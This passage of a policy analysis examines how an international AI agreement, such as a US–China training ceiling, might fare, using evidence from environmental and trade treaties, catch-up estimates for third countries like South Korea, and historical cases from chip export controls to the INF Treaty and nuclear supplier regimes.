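Bernauer and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They checked each text for certain features and compared how many countries had ratified the agreements with and without each feature by 2006, allowing for each agreement's subject and how long it had been open.

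| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Enforcement | +6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Specific targets deterred some countries from joining, as the traditional view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues concede that many of the enforcement clauses may exist only on paper, in which case governments had little to fear from them. An AI treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres would be a much harder test of whether governments will accept monitoring.

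The figure for developing countries means that treaties with such assistance had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar ones. Some of this difference may arise because negotiators offer assistance when they already want many members. Still, assistance seems able to offset the deterrent effect of strict targets. The Montreal Protocol combines specific targets, monitoring and enforcement with assistance for developing countries, and 164 countries had ratified it. The whaling convention, which has specific targets and monitoring but no assistance, had 32 ratifications.

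Counting ratifications doesn't measure how much a treaty changes behaviour, and it gives every country the same weight. For a training ceiling, a few states with advanced chip industries may matter more than a hundred others. The sample also leaves out problems so difficult that governments never agreed on a treaty.

### What happened when the trade regime grew

Trade offers a better way to measure depth, because economists can estimate how much an agreement changes its members' behavior. They use gravity models, which estimate how much two countries would normally trade based on factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) applies this approach to GATT and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. The paper's main data set has about 680,000 observations, each giving one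 country's imports from another in a year between 1948 and 2012.

When GATT had ten members, membership raised trade between them by about 20 percent. By around 1964, when it had roughly 60 members, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The WTO's effect was larger at first, almost 50 percent with 98 members, but it too had faded by 2005, when there were about 148. A stricter method of estimation confirmed the decline for the WTO but found no clear effect for GATT at any size, so the evidence for the earlier period is weaker.

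Bearce and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to consensus decision-making. Each new member gained the power to block new rules, and under GATT any government, including the one that had lost a case, could block a ruling. Countries could also replace forbidden tariffs with barriers the members had never agreed to ban. The WTO made rulings harder to block, but a single government could still stop the appointment of appeal judges, as the United States did until only one was left in December 2019. WTO members also ended the Doha round of negotiations in 2015 after 14 years without a comprehensive deal.

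A falling average does not prove that new members weakened the commitments of old ones. In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly*, Subramanian and Wei found a large overall effect on world trade, concentrated among industrial countries that had negotiated actively. If later members opened their markets less, the average would fall even if the founders traded as freely as before. That would resemble Gilligan's treaty with different duties for different states. But the long deadlock over new rules suggests that requiring consensus also did real damage.

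Both sets of findings can be true because they concern different stages. When negotiators first write a treaty, they can give each state its own duties and offer help to those that need it. A broad membership then need not make the treaty much shallower, which is roughly what Gilligan's model and the environmental treaties suggest. Once the treaty is running, each new member may gain a veto over changing or enforcing it. Bearce and colleagues make the same distinction between a regime's founding and its later growth.

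A treaty that imposes uniform duties can also lose the support of its most powerful member. Goldstein and Sykes argue that American support for the WTO eroded because of its consensus rule, an activist appeals body and the "single undertaking", which required members to accept a whole package of agreements. In their view, the original GATT was more flexible and easier to sustain politically. Deeper rules are not always better. *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) shows in a formal model that rival great powers can still cooperate efficiently on trade by fixing tariffs and leaving domestic standards to each government.

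### What climate clubs can and cannot do

Falkner thinks GATT's early success is a misleading precedent for climate clubs, although their supporters often cite it. GATT's members could keep much of the benefit for themselves, in the form of lower tariffs on their exports. A stable climate is a public good, so a club cannot reserve it for members. Negotiating in a smaller group also does not change the interests of a large emitter that wants to avoid the cost of cutting its emissions.

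Clubs can give great powers a place to talk, and they can help governments that already want to cut emissions share technology or link their carbon markets. But clubs are unlikely to persuade reluctant major emitters to take part, let alone force them to. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, which the Bush administration started as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, lasted only five years and had little visible effect on emissions. Its leading governments doubted that climate change was urgent.

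In *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) later sorted such proposals by what they require of members. Clubs based on broad political commitments are easy to set up and may encourage more ambitious policies, but they have little legal force. Clubs that negotiate targets can bargain more efficiently but still struggle over who should bear the costs. Clubs that rely on special benefits and sanctions, such as William Nordhaus's proposed tariff on imports from non-members, are the hardest to establish, and nobody has yet shown that they can stop free riding. In *Climate club politics*, Unger warns that scholars and politicians often overlook the gap between what clubs could achieve in theory and what they achieve in practice.

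This record is a reason for caution about a two-power agreement on AI. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was an easy commitment. A training ceiling would be harder because the United States and China would have to agree on how to divide the burden, and limiting the talks to two governments would not remove that conflict.

### Different duties in an AI agreement

If an agreement can set different duties for different states, adding middle powers need not weaken the commitments between the United States and China. For example, the two could promise to let each other's inspectors into their largest data centres, while Japan promised only to report large training runs. Japan's lighter duty would not give the United States or China a reason to inspect less.

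Unequal limits work best when harm adds up across states, as pollution does in Gilligan's model. They are riskier for weakest-link problems, where one state's failure is enough to cause the harm. If a single AI model above a training ceiling could cause it, every state able to train such a model would need the same limit, although inspections, deadlines and payments could still vary. For now, a common training ceiling should be easier to accept than a common limit on pollution, because most middle powers are well below any ceiling the US and China are likely to choose.

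The trade-off is most serious for capability denial. Suppose France would join only if its companies could keep publishing the weights of models that the agreement forbids others to release. That exemption would defeat the rule, because one source is enough to make a capability widely available. The United States and China would have to weaken the rule for everyone, leave France out, or offer it something in return for accepting the full rule. The case is simpler for countries that are willing to comply but lack the means to secure their models or laboratories. The environmental evidence suggests helping them meet the standard rather than lowering it.

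A testing standard exists to create some uniformity, and Gilligan noted that his result may not apply to coordination problems like this one. A larger drafting group might therefore settle for weaker methods. But countries can use the same method without all taking on the same duties. An agreement could require the United States and China to test each frontier model before release, while a country with no frontier developer would only have to recognise the results.

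Crisis rules involve little trade-off between depth and membership, because Britain and France could set up their own crisis channels with Beijing without changing the American one.

A treaty's voting rules may matter as much as its obligations. If South Korea or India joined a US–China treaty that required consensus, either could block tighter limits that both great powers wanted. To avoid this, the treaty could let the United States and China change their obligations to each other by themselves, and give each middle power a veto only over changes to its own. Some middle powers would probably object to these terms, because they would have no vote on the rules that most affect their safety.

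## When an outsider catches up: how long a two-power limit lasts

A US–China training ceiling would leave every other country free to improve its models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

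The estimate is for reaching today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues do not know how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence. They cite a 2025 chart of the best models by country from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their argument assumes that some third country is fairly close behind and could keep advancing after the leaders stopped, and that nobody would prevent it.

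An outsider catching up weakens a training ceiling more than it weakens a hotline or a testing standard. A hotline works just as well after a South Korean company releases a better model, and shared tests may become more useful as more countries have models to test. Capability denial can fail even sooner than a ceiling, because an outsider only has to reach the level at which a model becomes dangerous, which may be well below the frontier.

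### Who is third

South Korea ranks third by model quality. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis scored the South Korean models Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 at 47 and 42, the two highest scores outside the United States and China, while leading American models scored between 61 and 63. Stanford University's count of notable models released in 2025 also put South Korea third, with five, against 50 for the United States and 30 for China, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each (The Korea Times). Stanford later agreed to raise the South Korean figure to eight at the South Korean government's request, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

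These scores give a minimum for South Korea's lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) records a score of 51 on the same company's index for GPT-5.4, an American model released in March 2026. Motif 3 was therefore at least five months behind in August, and perhaps much further, since an American model may have passed 47 long before March. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That gap ranged from four months to 14, so no single figure for a country's lag is very reliable.

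South Korea already wants to catch up, whatever Washington and Beijing agree. Its government aims for 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models, which it calculated required a score above 57. The country's leading models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters, compared with several trillion for the largest American ones. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon blamed a shortage of chips for the way the national programme had worked and promised more of them for 2027 (Kim (2026), in *AAII*). Shin Jin-woo, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, said in The Star's *South Korea has five years to act on AI gap with China* (2026) that people often exaggerate the technology gap.

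AI chips, by contrast, are concentrated in the United States. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, and American cloud companies own part of it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. They knew of no major concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea.

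Other countries seem to use few of their chips to train very large models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. So for now, the country with the best models outside the two powers has few chips, and no other country has put a large stock of chips into a frontier model.

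An outsider can reach a fixed ceiling without owning a larger share of the world's chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes that countries outside the United States and China will own about 16 percent of AI computing power in 2031, slightly less than their share of deliveries since 2022. But Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a country with a constant share would have more than ten times as much computing power after two years. Growth would probably slow if the two powers stopped buying chips for ever larger training runs.

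### What released models already give outsiders

An outsider could start from the many strong models whose weights American and Chinese companies have already published. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. A British government institute puts it at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

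A treaty can't recall open-weight models that have already been released. MIRI wants to ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but Epoch AI lists several open-weight models above that limit, including DeepSeek V4 Pro at an estimated 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If any released model is already dangerous in the wrong hands, an agreement to deny others dangerous capabilities would come too late to contain that model.

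An outsider can also use released weights to build new models. Its engineers can train the released model further or train their own model on its answers, and either usually costs far less than starting from scratch. They still need chips and skill to go beyond what the original developer achieved.

The United States and China could stop the supply of the strongest open-weight models by themselves, because Chinese companies release most of them and American companies release most of the others. Outsiders would then have to work from models that were some months old when the agreement began. The agreement would need a rule against publishing weights as well as a training ceiling, because under a ceiling alone companies could still publish models below it and any larger ones they had trained before it took effect.

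### A catch-up formula

A simple formula can show how long an outsider might take to match today's frontier if the leaders stopped there. Suppose that the best existing model took G times as much computing power to train as the outsider can now put into one model. Each year the outsider's computing power grows by a factor c, and better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor e. After t years, its position has improved by (c × e)<sup>t</sup>. It catches up when that equals G, so:

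t = ln(G) ÷ (ln(c) + ln(e))

The table's tenfold gap is only an illustration, as are its other inputs except the yearly efficiency gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency has historically tripled each year.

| Computing power each year | Efficiency each year | Years to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Triples | 1.3 |
| No growth | Triples | 2.1 |
| No growth | Grows 1.5 times | 5.7 |
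| Falls by a fifth | Grows 1.5 times | 12.6 |

MIRI's "couple of years" is close to the second row, in which the outsider never gets another chip. Cutting off its chip supply adds less than a year to the result in the first row. Also slowing the improvement in methods adds more than three and a half years, so controlling chips may not be enough without some control over research. In the last row, the outsider's old chips wear out and it cannot replace them.

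A hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold gap, because the outsider's gains compound.

The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. Under a ceiling measured in FLOP, American and Chinese companies could keep improving their methods and build better models without using more computation. If everyone had the same methods, an outsider starting ten times below the ceiling and doubling its computing power each year would match today's best model in 1.3 years but would need 3.3 years to match the two powers. The shorter period is the relevant one if today's best models are already close to dangerous, while the longer one matters more to a government that mainly fears losing its lead.

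The formula leaves out several things that could shorten the wait. If a government pooled chips from many companies and gave a single project five times as much computing power, a tenfold gap would immediately shrink to a twofold one. A breakthrough could have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. They also warn that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up improvements in methods, in which case an estimate of threefold yearly gains would be too low.

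Other factors left out of the estimate could lengthen it. The outsider needs experienced researchers, good data, electricity and several months to train the model. It might also be slow to learn new methods if the leading companies stopped publishing them. South Korea has advanced partly by following others, so its past progress may be a poor guide to how fast it would move on its own.

### Leakage

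An outsider would do some catching up even without an agreement, so leakage is only the extra catching up that the two powers' restraint causes. For a training ceiling, the most useful measure of leakage is how much sooner the outsider closes the gap. Suppose an agreement sends customers and investment to an outsider, so that its computing power triples each year instead of doubling. If efficiency still triples each year, the outsider closes a tenfold gap in about 12 and a half months instead of 15, which is a fairly small difference. Restraint could also slow the outsider down. If the US and China stopped publishing research and this cut efficiency growth from three times a year to 1.5, while computing power kept doubling, the outsider would need 25 months.

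The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways leakage can occur. Companies outside the agreement can undercut those that must pay to comply. Companies inside it may then lobby their governments not to join, or secretly move research abroad. Researchers may also leave, and because few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful could make a large difference to a small country's programme. Outsiders can also work on better chips and methods, which would shrink the data centre needed to train a dangerous model.

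Monitoring outsiders is also expensive, even if they turn out to be harmless. The cost per member is highest at the start, when few members must watch many countries. Two great powers could probably afford this, but without the cooperation of those countries' governments, they would get less help from local authorities.

### MIRI's case for partial adoption

The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a pause without global coverage would leave some risk, but argues that a partial agreement can still work if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Members could then detect projects elsewhere, slow them down and, if necessary, disrupt them.

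MIRI's proposal would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They expect the limits to need revision, and the proposal would let a technical body change them quickly in an emergency.

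Fixed limits would weaken as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in just over four years, and a developer could then achieve it without being monitored. This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Members could not fund, host or teach the banned research anywhere, and their researchers would risk arrest if they went abroad to continue it.

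A low ceiling also has a disadvantage for a two-power agreement, because many outsiders could already cross it. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Running at half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over three weeks, but would need more than 60 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Many governments and companies outside the United States and China could get 1,000 such chips. So a lower ceiling is safer for the two powers, but more countries have to respect it from the first day.

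To address this, MIRI proposes tracking down existing chips and allowing no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside monitored facilities. That would be hard to do in a country that has not agreed to it. The proposed coalition also includes Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members because of their place in the chip supply chain. MIRI therefore argues that an agreement can work even if many countries stay out, but its argument gives little support to the idea that the United States and China could make one work alone.

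The threat to disrupt foreign projects would be most credible against a weak and isolated state. American or Chinese agents seem much less likely to destroy a data centre in France or India, which both have nuclear weapons. The two powers would probably need to persuade governments like these to cooperate.

### How quickly a party should be able to leave

If an outsider might catch up, the two powers will want to be able to withdraw from their agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests letting a party withdraw after four months' notice if it explains what extraordinary event made withdrawal necessary. In Finke's scenario, a country that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The parties need time to resume training before that country overtakes them.

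Finke based the notice period on construction times. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but the quickest build of a frontier facility so far took about four. If an outsider could be ready in four months, the parties should not have to wait longer than that. This is fairly short for a treaty, since about 72 percent of the agreements in a sample of 86 had longer notice periods.

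A four-month notice period looks reasonable if the parties notice the construction immediately. If they notice two months late, the outsider could begin training two months before they are free to do so. The parties might still finish first because they would already have larger data centres. Finke assumes, however, that the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. Better monitoring would allow a longer notice period.

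A short notice period also makes the agreement less reassuring to its members. If either country decided to leave, the other would have only four months' warning, so each might want to keep its chips and staff ready. An outsider could weaken the agreement in this way long before having a competitive model.

Finke's scenario has China and all NATO countries as parties, including France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. If only the United States and China were parties, progress in more countries could give either power a reason to leave. International law also sometimes allows a state to end a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks that an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify, but the conditions are strict and the other side could dispute whether they were met.

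### Korean chips and the 1986 semiconductor agreement

The United States and Japan made most of the world's computer chips in the mid-1980s. Japanese companies had pushed most American producers out of the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and the Americans accused them of selling below cost. In a September 1986 agreement, Japan promised to prevent such sales in the United States and in other countries. A confidential side letter recorded the expectation that foreign companies would have 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years.

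The US government soon decided that Japan was not keeping its promises, and in April 1987 it put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Japan's trade ministry pressed companies to make fewer chips, and memory prices rose sharply as demand recovered.

No such limit applied to South Korean companies. Samsung entered the DRAM market in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, then lost a great deal of money when prices collapsed. The higher prices of the late 1980s made its memory business profitable and helped pay for new factories. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

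This was leakage, because limits on Japanese sales made it more profitable for producers in a third country to expand. But the agreement does not explain all of Samsung's success, since the company started three years before it, had support from the South Korean government and invested through the slump. Samsung would probably have become a serious competitor anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The United States ended up dealing with South Korea separately, imposing anti-dumping duties on its memory chips in 1993.

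The European Community caused a different problem. The agreement made European computer makers pay more for Japanese chips, though no European government had consented to it. The Community complained under GATT, the trade treaty to which it, Japan and the United States all belonged. In 1988 a panel found that Japan's controls on export prices to third countries broke GATT's rules on export restrictions. Japan then changed the controls, and the 1991 agreement that replaced the original dropped the minimum-price system.

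Europe objected partly because Washington and Tokyo had set the terms for the European market. Cheap chips were not its only concern, since it also had its own chipmakers to protect, and in 1990 it arranged minimum prices with Japanese memory producers itself.

The promise about Japan's own market was more successful. Foreign companies' share of that market rose from less than 10 percent in 1986 to just over 20 percent at the end of 1992. Economists disagree about how much the agreement contributed to the increase. But the increase depended mainly on what Japanese customers bought, so neither South Korea nor Europe could easily prevent it. Outsiders could much more easily undermine the attempt to control prices around the world.

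A training ceiling would resemble the price controls if customers responded by paying for more capable models from elsewhere. Another risk is that open weights might help an AI company get started now, much as licensed technology helped Samsung. The timing is a little more encouraging, since Samsung took about six years after the agreement to become the leading producer, even with high prices and a design to start from.

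### China, Russia and the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for another decade. China was not a party and built a large force of missiles in the banned range. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had signed it.

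The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019, after giving the required six months' notice. Its formal reason was that Russia had developed and deployed the 9M729, a cruise missile with a banned range. The Obama administration had first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, then spent years trying to bring it back into compliance. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations, but the NATO allies supported the US finding.

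China was also part of the argument. In October 2018, Donald Trump announced that he intended to leave the treaty and said the United States would develop the missiles it banned unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. Soon after the withdrawal, American officials said they wanted to place new missiles in Asia. Russia had also complained about outsiders. In 2007, Vladimir Putin objected that several countries near Russia were acquiring missiles that the treaty denied to Moscow.

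Russia's violation was probably the more important cause of the treaty's end in 2019. China had been outside the treaty for all 31 years, and the United States had stayed in through most of the Chinese build-up. It could stay because the treaty allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, which gave American commanders other ways to reach Chinese targets. If Russia had complied, an American president would have found it much harder to justify withdrawal to the European allies. But China's missiles made the treaty less valuable to Washington, so it had less reason to keep trying to save the treaty after Russia cheated.

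The treaty was also effective for a long time despite China's absence. It removed missiles that had threatened European cities, and that benefited Europe whatever happened in Asia. A training ceiling might not work as well with a country outside it. If a single model is enough to cause the harm, a company in South Korea or France could train one and undo what the United States and China had achieved, even if both still complied.

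## States that supply chips or host data centres

Training a model above a high compute ceiling takes a very large number of advanced chips, and neither the United States nor China can make the best ones alone. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan carry out production steps that nobody else can yet do as well. Their governments could help the two powers enforce an AI agreement, or help others get around it. Countries that host data centres have similar influence, because a company can train a model on chips it rents abroad.

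### How the world makes an AI chip

Nvidia and other American companies design most of the world's AI chips and send the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for this step and the machines that spread them on the wafer. TSMC then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea.

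| Step | Leading suppliers | Rough share of world sales, 2025 | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | A prototype |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70%, and more for the most advanced chips | SMIC, several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% | CXMT, about two generations behind |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 90% | Local makers, mainly for older processes |

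SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made chips of the "7-nanometre" generation since about 2022, using ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. TSMC reached that generation in 2018 and started "2-nanometre" production in late 2025. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. China still depends on imports for less advanced machines too. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, even though it cannot sell its best machines there (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

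### When control of one step gives leverage

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn a commercial network into a weapon. Many networks grow unevenly, so most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and the domestic institutions to use that authority. It can then collect information about everyone who uses the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect").

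Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to find organisations funding terrorists, according to a review in Lawfare. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

The strength of a chokepoint in the chip supply chain also depends on how quickly a cutoff does damage. World AI computing power has been more than tripling each year, so a country that had kept pace and then received no new chips for a year would have about 30 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. A cutoff of new lithography machines takes longer to hurt, because chip factories can keep using the ones they have. A ban on servicing those machines would work faster than a ban on new sales.

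Two states can also have authority over the same hub. ASML is subject to Dutch law, but the United States has legal authority over its EUV machines too, because they contain a light source that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. This makes it hard for the Netherlands to use ASML against the United States.

### The American chip controls and the allies they needed

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarised and tightened these controls.

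The United States could do much to limit China's access to advanced chips on its own. It could stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China and stop American companies from supplying equipment to China's advanced chip factories. It could also stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, because the foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some foreign goods made with American technology. Americans also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, wherever their employer was based.

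But China could still buy chipmaking equipment from ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon. The Netherlands had blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, after American lobbying, but ASML could still sell its best DUV machines there. If the Dutch and Japanese governments had done nothing, American toolmakers would have lost customers to rivals in those countries, and China would have lost much less.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan then required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July, and the Netherlands required them for advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines from September. Both acted under their own laws without naming China as the target. Both had security concerns, but they also knew that Washington might extend its rules to their companies if they refused.

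Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Many of those machines were older models that the Dutch measures still allowed, and some filled earlier orders, so the delay explains only part of the rise.

In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to some of these older ASML models. The Dutch government took over licensing of those models in September 2024. That December, the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, in effect rewarding them for keeping their own controls.

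American policy has since moved in both directions. Donald Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could ship its H200 AI chip to China, according to a Reuters timeline in BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security then began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, a change it announced in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition in the Federal Register text caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Sales of finished American chips to China make it harder for the United States to ask the Netherlands to give up selling chipmaking machines there.

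Congress is nevertheless considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would put more pressure on the allies. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on chipmaking equipment and servicing. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. Quell reports that the bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

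Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the US bill to curb ASML, and would consider countermeasures if it passed (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). Supporters have attached it to the annual US defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

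ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's work on competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Dassen has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because Chinese toolmakers can win customers more easily when those customers cannot buy from ASML. If so, a government weakens a chokepoint the more it uses it.

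### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It was based in Paris, operated from 1950 to 1994, and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. CoCom operated without a treaty. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

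In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the company described the machines as simpler models in its export papers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the control equipment. The Soviet navy could use the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to detect, although some had become quieter before the machines arrived.

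A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials initially found nothing wrong and acted only after the United States pressed them with further evidence. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Japan raised its penalties and hired more people to check exports.

Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, but that did not prevent the sale. The rules depended on each government's ability to catch violations by its own companies, and Japan got better at this only after the scandal. Neutral countries could cooperate without joining. In the 1980s Austria, Sweden and Switzerland tightened their export controls, partly to keep their access to American technology.

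CoCom is an imperfect precedent for a US–China agreement because its members were allies working against a common adversary. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, the Netherlands and Japan would have to help enforce a rule that bound the United States as well as China, whose purchases they now restrict.

### Suppliers, buyers and "thwarters"

American and Soviet efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, since the two rivals worked together to restrain suppliers. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe describes a market in which suppliers compete to sell technology that could help buyers build a bomb. Great powers act as "thwarters" who try to stop the most dangerous sales and attach safeguards to others. Gheorghe argues that smaller states cannot do this because they lack the economic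 and military strength to limit the competition.

Competition among suppliers gets the buyer better prices and looser conditions on how it may use the technology. This holds even when the buyer negotiates with only one supplier, because that supplier knows it could lose the sale to a rival. Gheorghe shows how quickly a buyer's options multiply with the example of a buyer that has ten suppliers and can choose which four to set against each other in 210 ways.

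According to the theory, thwarting works best with one great power, less well with two, and worst with several. With two or more, it also works less well the more intense their rivalry is. The history fits this fairly well. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when relations between the superpowers were mostly hostile, and two did so between 1975 and 1990. Between 1991 and 2014, one more acquired them and one gave them up. These numbers are small, though, and the spread of the non-proliferation treaty could explain some of the pattern.

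India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974 showed why the superpowers needed other suppliers to cooperate. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. The guidelines were not legally binding, and each member applied them through its own export laws.

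France took part even though it did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1992. Under American pressure, it also gave up plans to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan. West Germany, however, went ahead with a large nuclear deal with Brazil. So the superpowers could get substantial help from a supplier outside their treaty, but they could not stop every sale.

The market for advanced AI chips is easier to control than the nuclear market was. Gheorghe notes that a buyer cannot play suppliers off against one another if only one exists. Nuclear technology almost always had more than one supplier, while EUV machines have only one. But the United States and China are still competing over the chips they would have to control together. China could also become an alternative supplier. If Chinese companies made enough good AI chips to export, Dutch and Taiwanese restraint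 would achieve little unless China also restrained its exports.

### Data centres on someone else's soil

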